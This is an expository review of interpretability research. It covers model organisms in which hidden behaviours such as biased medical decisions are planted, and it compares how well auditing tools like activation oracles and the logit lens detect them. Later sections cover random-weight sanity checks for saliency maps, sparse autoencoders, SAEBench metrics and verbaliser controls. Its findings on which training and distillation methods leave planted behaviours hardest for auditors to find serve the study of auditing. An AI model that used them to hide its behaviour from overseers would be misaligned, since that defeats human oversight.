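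They tested four tools, in most cases on the difference in activity between the organism and an earlier version of the same model:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity in words.
- **Steering** adds the average difference to the organism's activity while it writes. An investigator compares the altered texts with normal ones and guesses the behaviour.
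- The **logit lens** uses the model's own final step to turn internal activity into probabilities for words. Its score is the total probability of behaviour-related words among the top 100.
- The **Jacobian lens** does the same but corrects for changes that later layers would make.

Matching the strength of the behaviour matters because a model that brings up submarines in 80% of its military answers gives an investigator more evidence than one that does so in 30%. If document-trained models showed their behaviour more often, benchmark results could be misread as evidence that the behaviour was more visible inside the model. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the variants showed the behaviour about equally often on test prompts. The OLMo rates were 23–31% for the cake facts, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. On 1,000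 unrelated prompts, the trained models showed their behaviour 0.14% of the time on average.

They also checked whether an investigator could guess the behaviour from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It often could for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so a tool's success on those models would have proved little. The main results exclude those models, their Gemma counterparts and all models distilled from either. These models were probably among the easiest, so excluding them more likely narrowed the reported differences than created them.

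Large differences remained. These are the logit lens scores for the OLMo submarine models in the last two of the network's 16 layers:

| Training | Shows the behaviour | Score, second-to-last layer | Score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | **0.101** | 0.208 |
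| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | **0.687** |

In the last layer, the easiest variant scored 20 times as high as the hardest, although the hardest showed the behaviour slightly more often. One layer earlier, the easiest variant had the lowest score of the five. An evaluator who built only one variant and read only one layer could therefore have reported a high or a low score, depending on which they chose. Access to the earlier model was also essential, because without the subtraction no variant scored above 0.00002 in the last layer.

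Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. The paper reports one exception for the logit lens, a high score on Italian food, but this came from a middle layer where the paper estimates that the Italian food scores did not rise above noise. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods varied by behaviour and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for the cake facts, which were hard to detect anyway.

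Sparse autoencoders did so poorly that the main results omit them. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 Gemma variants scored above the noise level, with 0.062 against 0.057. That test used a single ready-made autoencoder, so it is weak evidence about the method in general.

### Mixing and distillation

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data worked less reliably than Minder and colleagues had reported. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. They used one unrelated example for every relevant one, whereas the earlier study had seen an effect with one for every ten.

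Matching the models on the strength of the behaviour may explain part of the disagreement. If mixing in unrelated data weakens the behaviour, that accounts for some of the lost visibility, and matching removes this effect. Matching sometimes meant showing the mixed model more relevant examples. On the cake facts, the preference-trained OLMo model with mixed data saw about 6,750 relevant pairs, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. But for Italian food, the mixed model saw a tenth as many pairs in total as the unmixed one, at ten times the learning rate. The explanation needs a direct test because the studies also differ in their models and tools, and many of the unrelated examples in the later study were duplicates.

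Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" that already has the behaviour, had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 students, each from a different base model than its teacher's, and matched them for strength in the same way. They excluded nine, including one that wrote incoherently, which left 87. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of judgements for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for the organisms trained directly. For students of preference-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%.

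They suggest that the usual training data are stylistically odd and leave a signature. They think a student avoids this because it learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers. But the hidden behaviour was easy to detect in some students. Those whose teachers had only received written instructions to show the behaviour were among the highest-scoring, although some also revealed it in unrelated answers.

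### When training damages the organism

Narrow training can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a model organism should resemble its base model in everything but the planted behaviour. They measure general knowledge with a multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and conversation with open-ended questions (MT-Bench). They also check whether a judge can tell the organism's written reasoning from the base model's, and whether Minder and colleagues' method reveals what the training was about.

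Wang and colleagues applied these checks to Pando, a set of model organisms that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each organism answers yes or no to whether someone should buy a car, following a hidden rule such as "yes if the car dates from 2010 or earlier". The 80 organisms in the main test had been trained only on one-word answers. Their conversation scores averaged 85.7% of the base model's, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with preference pairs to follow the same rules, which recovered much of the loss.

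One model organism accepted or rejected cars using a hidden rule that depended mainly on brand. An investigator saw ten of its decisions along with the logit lens output and wrote a rule, which another model applied to 90 new cars. With the original organism, the investigator wrote a rule about price alone in four of five attempts, and typical accuracy was 0.56. With the retrained organism, the word "BMW" appeared near the top of the logit lens output for most of the BMWs it rejected. The investigator then wrote a rule involving both brand and price in four of five attempts, and accuracy rose to 0.76.

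Among the 80 organisms, those that recovered the most knowledge and conversational ability also gained the most with the logit lens. The four measures together explained 25% of the variation in those gains, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. In the other eight investigator setups, no link persisted when the researchers left out one organism at a time. The analysis relates changes in the measures to changes in the tools' scores, so it doesn't establish that retraining raised the average scores.

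Among the original organisms, higher ability correlated with better rule recovery for every investigator that used a language model, including one that saw only the ten decisions and no tool output. The organism's general knowledge could not have helped that investigator. The correlations arose because some hidden rules were both easier to guess and less damaging to learn, and they disappeared once the analysis accounted for rule difficulty.

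### A correlation of 0.76

Wang and colleagues then reran two of the tools on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo organisms. The logit lens tended to do better on organisms that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.92). The correlations with conversation and natural reasoning were 0.61 and 0.58. This suggests that damage to a model can make its hidden behaviour harder for a tool to detect, which is the opposite of the problem with readable traces.

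The correlation between an organism's general knowledge and its logit lens score holds only when the logit lens is applied to the organism alone. With the base model subtracted, it falls to 0.16, and for activation oracles it is slightly negative. Differences in training method also account for most of the correlation. Preference-trained organisms usually had both more knowledge and higher logit lens scores than organisms trained on transcripts or documents, so some other effect of preference training could be responsible.

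The scores behind the correlation are also tiny, ranging from 0.00016 to 0.00087 for the submarine models. Szablewski and colleagues found no signal above noise for the logit lens in the middle layer without subtraction. The words counted as related to submarines include "rail", "defenders" and a fragment of "buccaneer". The comparison omits the base model, which might produce some of the same words. If it does, a model organism could score higher just by staying close to the base model, whether or not the tool found the planted behaviour.

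In a larger test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because a patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment because a patient is young, or choosing low doses because a patient is Asian. They kept the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For the gender and age biases, it revealed less in models that conversed better (−0.40 and −0.49). Damage to a model's abilities can therefore lower or raise a tool's score, depending on the behaviour.

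### Which tools each distortion helps

The biases in the two directions do not cancel out, because they affect different tools. A readable trace mostly helps tools that compare the organism with an earlier version of the model, while lost ability mostly hurts methods that rely on what the organism writes, and perhaps also the logit lens when applied to the organism alone. When asked to justify a decision, one of the original Pando models gave no reason because it had learned to produce a single word. Asking such a model for an explanation looks useless, which makes any tool that reads internal activity look better by comparison.

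Of the five OLMo variants, the submarine model with integrated training has the lowest best-layer score when the logit lens subtracts the earlier model (0.034) and the highest when the lens is applied to the organism alone (0.00087). Choosing this organism for a benchmark instead of another variant would therefore lower the score of the first version of the tool and raise the score of the second.

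The evidence for readable traces is stronger than the evidence that damage lowers scores. The evidence for traces comes from direct readouts on 33 model organisms and an experiment that removed the trace. The evidence on damage is mostly correlational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the correlation changes sign between behaviours.

### How the builders have responded

Sheshadri and colleagues knew of Minder and colleagues' result when they designed AuditBench, so they varied the training to keep their conclusions from resting on one method. This revealed the gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models. But all 56 models got their behaviour from a short round of imitation training on a finished model. AuditBench reports how strongly each model shows its behaviour but does not match the models on this, as Szablewski and colleagues point out. Differences in strength could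 therefore explain some of the gap between the two groups.

Researchers disagree about whether to mix ordinary data into the training of model organisms. Minder and colleagues recommend it as a remedy for readable traces. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. For example, models trained on chat data full of bullet points began to reason in bullet points. Their medical model organisms had almost no readable trace to begin with, so mixing could do little to reduce it. It would be sensible to measure the trace first and mix in ordinary data only if there is one.

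Their own remedy is to average the weights of the organism with those of its base model:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{base}}+q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

At $q=1$ the organism is unchanged, and at $q=0$ the planted behaviour is gone. In one model with the age bias, medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered as $q$ fell. Lowering $q$ to 0.8 did not weaken the bias, but at 0.6 it was too weak to count as planted. Merged organisms had the best combined scores on all three biases, though Wang and colleagues warn that these measures are only proxies for realism and that builders could over-optimise them.

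### What a realistic organism would need

A more realistic model organism would learn its hidden behaviour during main training, among a great deal of unrelated material. It would keep the base model's abilities and show the behaviour only in the right circumstances, at a rate that the benchmark reports. Integrated training comes closest to this, but it requires the original training data and changes only one late stage of training. Each run took about four hours on four high-end processors, compared with half an hour on one for the usual methods. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier in training to be even harder to find, but they have not tested this.

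Distillation is cheaper than integrated training, and with the right teacher it can produce model organisms whose behaviour is at least as hard to identify. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 6.0% of judgements for students whose teachers received preference training after the model was finished, compared with 10.8% for integrated training. The behaviour was easier to identify in students whose teachers were trained on transcripts or documents. However, organisms that are harder to read are not necessarily more realistic, because a behaviour that arose naturally might leave a plain trace, for example if it came from a large block of similar training data. Checking this would require models with naturally acquired behaviours that researchers had already identified by other means, and none of these studies includes any.

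Realism also depends on which models the investigator can access. Most of the strong results for internal tools need an earlier version of the model to subtract. Szablewski and colleagues note that many real models have no natural comparison of this kind. A company auditing its own model will often have earlier versions, but an outside auditor may not, so a benchmark should report scores both with and without access to an earlier version.

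Small models can show that a benchmark is fragile. If scores for the same behaviour, shown equally often, vary 20-fold with the training method in a model with 1 billion parameters, an evaluator cannot assume that the method does not affect scores in a larger one. Small models are much weaker evidence about which tool will work best on a large model, since switching between two models of the same size sometimes changed the ranking of the training methods. Szablewski and colleagues also think their models are probably too small for sophisticated behaviours such as deception. Size alone does not remove the readable traces, which Minder and colleagues found in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest models in any of these studies are AuditBench's, at 70 billion parameters, but they were not matched. Planting one behaviour at the same strength in models of increasing size would show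 whether the spread between training methods shrinks with size.

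## Scores that random features and untrained models also reach

Evaluators can test an explanation method by planting a known behaviour in a model for it to find. They can also use random controls, which remove what the method was meant to find.

Suppose an explanation method scores 0.90 on a trained model and 0.88 on a copy with random weights (these numbers are invented). The copy has learned nothing, so only the 0.02 difference could be evidence that the method found something the trained model had learned. Unless the explanations contain something true about the copy, its score of 0.88 is mostly bias.

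ROAR also used random importance scores as a control. For explanations in words, a language model that sees only the text can serve as a similar control. But an untrained network still computes something, and random features of a trained network still reflect part of what that network learned, so a method that describes either accurately deserves some of its score.

### Saliency maps on randomised networks

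Adebayo and colleagues made this control well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each method's saliency maps (feature attributions drawn as pictures) before and after. The gradient's maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed while only the upper layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed.

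Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the outcome depends partly on the images. If every picture shows one prominent object, accurate maps of very different networks may all mark that object, so the maps will seem not to depend on the network. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the earlier conclusions may have come from the choice of task.

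*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) objects to using the test to rank explanation methods. When random weights replace the upper layers, the lower layers stay intact, and their most active parts will probably still influence the output strongly, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. A test that counts every change as a success favours noisy maps, and the paper showed that uninformative maps could score well on it. The test can expose a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to rank other methods.

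### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the original models and on several altered versions:

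- Pythia as it was before training began.
- Pythia with new random weights that had the same mean and spread as the trained ones. In one version, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input) were random too, and in another they kept their trained values.
- Trained Pythia with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice. This version should score at chance.

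Heap and colleagues scored the interpretability of 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed close to 0.5. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise version in how well the SAE reconstructed the model's activity. On small models, the randomised versions scored lower, so the gap between them and the trained model was wider. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

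One measure that did separate them was the spread of a feature's activity over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$ in its top passages, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature's entropy is 0 if it is active on only one token and 3 if it is equally active on eight. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, which means that many features were responding to one or two particular tokens. For example, one feature from the 20th layer of a randomised model was active on "Stark" in the names of a city, a lighting company and Tony Stark. Some features in trained models were active on many different tokens and still had descriptions that fitted well. In randomised models, descriptions tended to fit worse the more widely a feature's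 activity was spread.

A short calculation shows how a random network can produce such features. Suppose the input activity is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list with few active entries (such as "this token is Stark") and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed but $z$ has not, so an SAE can still find it. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues got similar results when they passed artificial data through a small random network. They also saw signs that random networks can make activity sparser than the input, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

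A description such as "active on the word Stark" can be true even of a random model. The score is still a valid measure of how well the description predicts activity. But people often read it as evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned, and as evidence of that, it is inflated. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that SAEs find learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them.

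Some faults do lower the score. SAEs trained on only a million tokens instead of a billion scored much lower in the later layers of one Pythia model. But an SAE with far too few features was about as interpretable as a normal one, even though it reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse.

### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE instead. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which features are active, and the decoder stores a direction for each feature, which the SAE adds to the rebuilt activity whenever that feature is active. They built three controls:

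- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights decide which features respond to what. Only the thresholds for activity and the decoder learn.

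The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces. In the probing test, the evaluator picks the feature that best separates texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. In the editing test, the evaluator transfers feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of success at making the intended change and success at leaving everything else unchanged.

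These are the results for BatchTopK, an SAE design that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, with about 160 active per token:

| Measure | Full SAE | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | **0.852** | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one feature | **0.721** | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five features | **0.849** | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
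| Editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | **0.728** | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract compares the controls with full SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure is for the frozen decoder, and the editing figure is for the soft-frozen decoder. The abstract doesn't specify which control the interpretability figure is for, but the body of the paper gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

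Choosing the best control for each metric is a fair way to test whether that metric alone is enough to certify an SAE, since one counterexample shows that it isn't. It is less fair to evaluators who require good scores on all the metrics together. No control in the table came within 0.06 of the full SAE on explained variance, and the one that matched it on editing scored 0.13 lower on probing with five features.

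Full SAEs also did better more often than the headline result suggests. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons per metric, across two designs and three model layers. The full SAE's lead was statistically significant in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one feature and 20 for editing. Real differences may also have gone undetected in the other comparisons, because each SAE had only three runs.

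Some of the near-ties on editing are uninformative. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it gets no credit for the intended change but full credit for leaving everything else alone. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE had collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy of exactly 50%, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the full SAE. Editing barely worked with any SAE at that layer, so the similar scores reflect the test more than the features.

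### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

One objection to the soft-frozen control is that its directions can still move. Korznikov and colleagues respond by calculating that, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given true direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. The SAE therefore almost certainly can't represent that direction exactly.

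That rules out an exact match but allows a partial one. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with almost any direction at a right angle to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Up to 36% of a soft-frozen direction, measured by squared length, can therefore be learned. The best of 73,728 untouched random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given true direction.

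Korznikov and colleagues also tested tighter limits. The table adds the share that can be learned under each limit, and the frozen decoder that starts from the same kind of random directions:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Share that can be learned | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (full SAE) | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
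| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The objection is strong for explained variance and editing. Allowing 10% of each direction to change raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and editing from 0.562 to 0.681. The soft-frozen editing result is therefore weak evidence that random directions are good enough for editing. The objection fails for probing, because completely frozen directions did as well as slightly movable ones. This is unsurprising, since the probe reads only which features are active, and the encoder was free to learn that.

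The frozen encoder's random features probably score well because they take their input from a trained model. If that model represents sentiment strongly, many random combinations of its activity will be correlated with sentiment, and the evaluator picks the best one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. This explanation is weaker because purely coincidental matches would disappear on new text.

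### High explained variance with few true features

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and sparsity, and counted a true feature as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

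In the more realistic version of the data, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature) and Matryoshka (which trains nested sets of features so that the smaller sets also work alone) each recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three out of 3,200, though it still explained about 67% of the variance.

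The TopK result shows that the task was possible with this data, even though the other designs failed. It also strengthens the case against explained variance in this experiment, since an SAE with 43% of the features and one with 7% had about the same explained variance.

Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK has the same advantage on real models, because partly frozen TopK SAEs nearly matched the fully trained one there. But their main argument is that the usual metrics can't distinguish learned features from random ones. If so, a near-tie on those metrics can't show that the fully trained SAE failed to learn the right features, and its advantage on real models remains untested.

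They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, artificial data in which features depend on one another. With 20 active features, the results were:

| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity of true features to their closest match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The paper presents these results as confirmation, because three of the designs again had high explained variance but poor recovery. But the two measures rank the designs in the same order. On these data, explained variance overstated how well the designs did in absolute terms but still identified the best one.

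### An audit of SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its metrics. Besides interpretability, editing and the original probing test on five datasets, these included a newer probing test on 113 datasets and two tests based on removing features:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** The evaluator trains a classifier to recognise a profession from texts in which, say, every doctor is a man, so that it learns to rely on gender. The evaluator then removes the $N$ features most closely tied to gender. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the bias that this recovers.
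- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** The evaluator trains one classifier for each of several professions and removes the $N$ features whose loss does most damage to one of them. The score is the extra damage to that classifier compared with the others.

As one check, Chanin ran two random controls on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One control shuffled the decoder, so that each feature was active at the right times but had another feature's direction. The other had random weights throughout and the same average number of active features. SCR and TPP removed ten features here:

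| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 features (reduced set of datasets) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 5 features (newer test) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The completely random SAE scored lower on all six metrics. This doesn't contradict Korznikov and colleagues, whose controls left half of the SAE free to learn. Shuffling the decoder didn't change the probing and interpretability scores, because neither metric uses the decoder directions. An SAE could therefore score well on both and be useless for editing the model.

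SCR and TPP passed both of these controls, but they did badly in the rest of the audit. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points along the way. In a separate experiment, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and correlated each metric with how closely the SAE's directions matched them. The table gives the correlations, and the trend during training for a BatchTopK SAE with 100 active features:

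| | 10 features removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR: correlation with the truth | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR: change per billion tokens | −0.033 | −0.103 | −0.060 |
| TPP: correlation with the truth | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP: change per billion tokens | +0.028 | −0.056 | −0.062 |

Even at its standard setting of ten features, SCR fell during training for some of the SAE designs. TPP rose at ten features and fell at 50 or more for all four SAEs. Neither metric has a feature count at which it both agrees well with the truth on artificial data and improves as real SAEs train. TPP with 500 features did fairly well on the artificial data but got worse as real SAEs trained. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, also got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

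This may be because good SAEs need fewer features for each concept. If two features carry all the information about gender, removing ten also removes eight unrelated ones, and removing 500 removes 498. A poor SAE spreads that information over many features, so when a large number are removed, a larger share of them are relevant. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

The probing test on 113 datasets performed best. Its scores were nearly the same on repeated runs, rose steadily with training and separated the four SAEs more clearly than any other metric except those for reconstruction error. The 113 datasets are real text, so the comparison with true features used an artificial version of probing. The evidence that the original test measures quality accurately therefore depends partly on how closely the artificial version resembles it.

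### Separating noise, inflation and favouring

**Noise.** Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs with one run each must differ by about

$$t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt2\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. For the newer probing test with five features, that is 0.008. It is 0.035 for the original probing test with one feature and 0.086 for SCR with 500 features removed. TPP with ten features removed averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so a single run says very little.

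By this standard, the gap of 0.029 between the full SAE and the frozen decoder on probing is too small to establish with one run of each. Training adds more noise. When Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores reliably differed between versions. On SCR and TPP with ten features, a different version scored best for every seed, which would happen by chance about 38% of the time. More runs would fix this kind of error.

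The original probing test gives a random SAE an inflated score of 0.744, which more runs would not change. Guessing scores 0.5 and the trained SAE scores 0.858, so the random SAE covers about two-thirds of the distance between them. Scores also bunch together near the top. On artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 features to detect a single true feature. Yet the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the probing scores alone would make all these SAEs look nearly perfect.

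A test that picks the best feature for each concept can favour larger SAEs, because having more features gives more chances of a good match. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features to labels that people had given to images. For this reason, the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the number of features went from 128 to 4,096. Such tests should compare SAEs of equal size or subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

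Probing also seems to give higher scores to SAEs with many active features. Weak activation where a feature should be inactive doesn't lower the score, since the probe learns its own threshold. On artificial data, scores from probing for single features with 16 SAE features had a correlation of +0.49 with the accuracy of the feature directions but −0.22 with whether features were active at the right times. People name features by when they are active, so the timing matters too.

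SCR may favour particular designs. When ten features were removed, SCR scores fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs and rose slightly for a Matryoshka SAE with 50 active features. Longer training would therefore shift the ranking in favour of that Matryoshka SAE. The BatchTopK SAEs were probably not getting worse, because interpretability, the two probing tests and the main editing score improved for all four SAEs over the same period.

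### Metrics that pass random controls

Token entropy separated trained from random language models, but it doesn't measure feature quality. A feature for a single word has low entropy but may be exactly right, and the noise version of Pythia had high entropy throughout. Board games give a firmer test because the state of the board is known. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) in which SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to rare inputs the way concepts in language correspond to rare words. A random network would then have less structure in its inputs to pass along.

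Klotz and colleagues proposed two metrics for SAEs on image models in June 2026 and tested them against an untrained SAE and against random activity. The data were bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. Their matching score looks for a small group of features that is active on the same images as a label. Suppose photographs 1 to 4 out of eight show a striped belly. Feature A is active on 1 and 2, and feature B on 3, 4 and 5. The score is F1, which combines the share of active images that have the label (precision) with the share of labelled images that are active (recall):

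$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Feature A alone scores 0.67 and feature B alone scores 0.57, but counting an image as active if either feature is active gives 0.89. The procedure picks the best feature, sets aside the images it covers, and adds the feature that best fits the remaining images. It repeats this until the score stops improving or the group has three features.

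A match might still come from something that tends to occur with the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a plain breast changed to a spotted one or an umbrella removed from a street. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. For each pair, they recorded whether the matched group switched on (+1), switched off (−1) or stayed as it was (0). The second metric, TAPAScore, is

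$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average for attributes that were added and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average for those that were removed. Random features switch on about as often as they switch off, so their changes cancel out. The score was close to zero for both controls on both sets of images, and the matching score also fell clearly.

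Three older metrics did worse. The first measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, and it hardly distinguished trained SAEs from the controls. The second checks whether a predictor can use the features to tell concepts apart, and it failed on the birds but not on the scenes. The third measures whether images that were close together in the model's activity stay close together in the SAE. The untrained SAE scored higher on it than the trained ones, which is less surprising given that random projections tend to preserve distances.

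This study used easy controls. SCR and TPP also give a completely random SAE a score near zero, yet they failed other tests. Klotz and colleagues did not try partly frozen SAEs, which would be much harder to tell apart from full ones. Agreement with human labels also measures plausibility more than fidelity, because a feature that the model uses gets no credit if nobody labeled it. The features were not perfectly selective either. Groups matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged still switched in 12% of cases on the scenes and 21% on the birds.

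The two new metrics also rank SAEs differently. For TopK SAEs trained on the birds with CLIP, a widely used image model, the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 features, even after the untrained score was subtracted. TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. Across all the SAEs tested on the scenes, the two metrics were almost uncorrelated when matching used groups of features and negatively correlated when it used single features. Klotz and colleagues recommend reporting both metrics and choosing an SAE of moderate size.

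## Explanations in words that can be produced without looking inside the model

A control that uses only the input text matters most for explanations in words, because a capable language model can often guess a plausible answer from that text, and plausible answers are often correct.

To turn a model's internal activity into sentences, researchers run a text through the model, called the target, and copy the numbers that make up its activity at one layer. They insert these numbers into a second language model, the verbaliser, where it would normally process a word, and ask it a question about them. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target, sometimes with extra training, so the two represent words similarly.

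Suppose the target has processed a sentence that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser, asked for the country's currency, answers "dollar". The target may have recalled the dollar while processing the sentence, so the verbaliser could read the answer from the target's activity. But the activity may contain only the country's name, and the verbaliser may have recalled the currency itself. A benchmark that counts correct answers scores both cases the same. Distinguishing them requires a question that the two models would answer differently. If researchers trained the target to give the peso as the US currency, a verbaliser that read the answer from the target's activity would say "peso", while one that read only the country's name would still say "dollar".

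### A control that sees only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing benchmarks require information from inside the target model. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activity of a single token into a language model (the verbaliser) that has not been trained for the task. LIT (latent interpretation tuning) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activity of all the tokens. As a control, they gave the same language model, without that training, the original text and the question.

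The six tasks came from earlier papers on verbalisers, and their answers were facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3, the text-only control averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, another open model, the control averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

The scoring rules did not favour the control. An answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which penalised the control because it tended to answer at length. Patchscopes produced one output for each layer of the verbaliser and got credit if any of them contained the answer. When Li and colleagues allowed it only one output, from a single layer, its average on Llama 3 fell to about 0.10.

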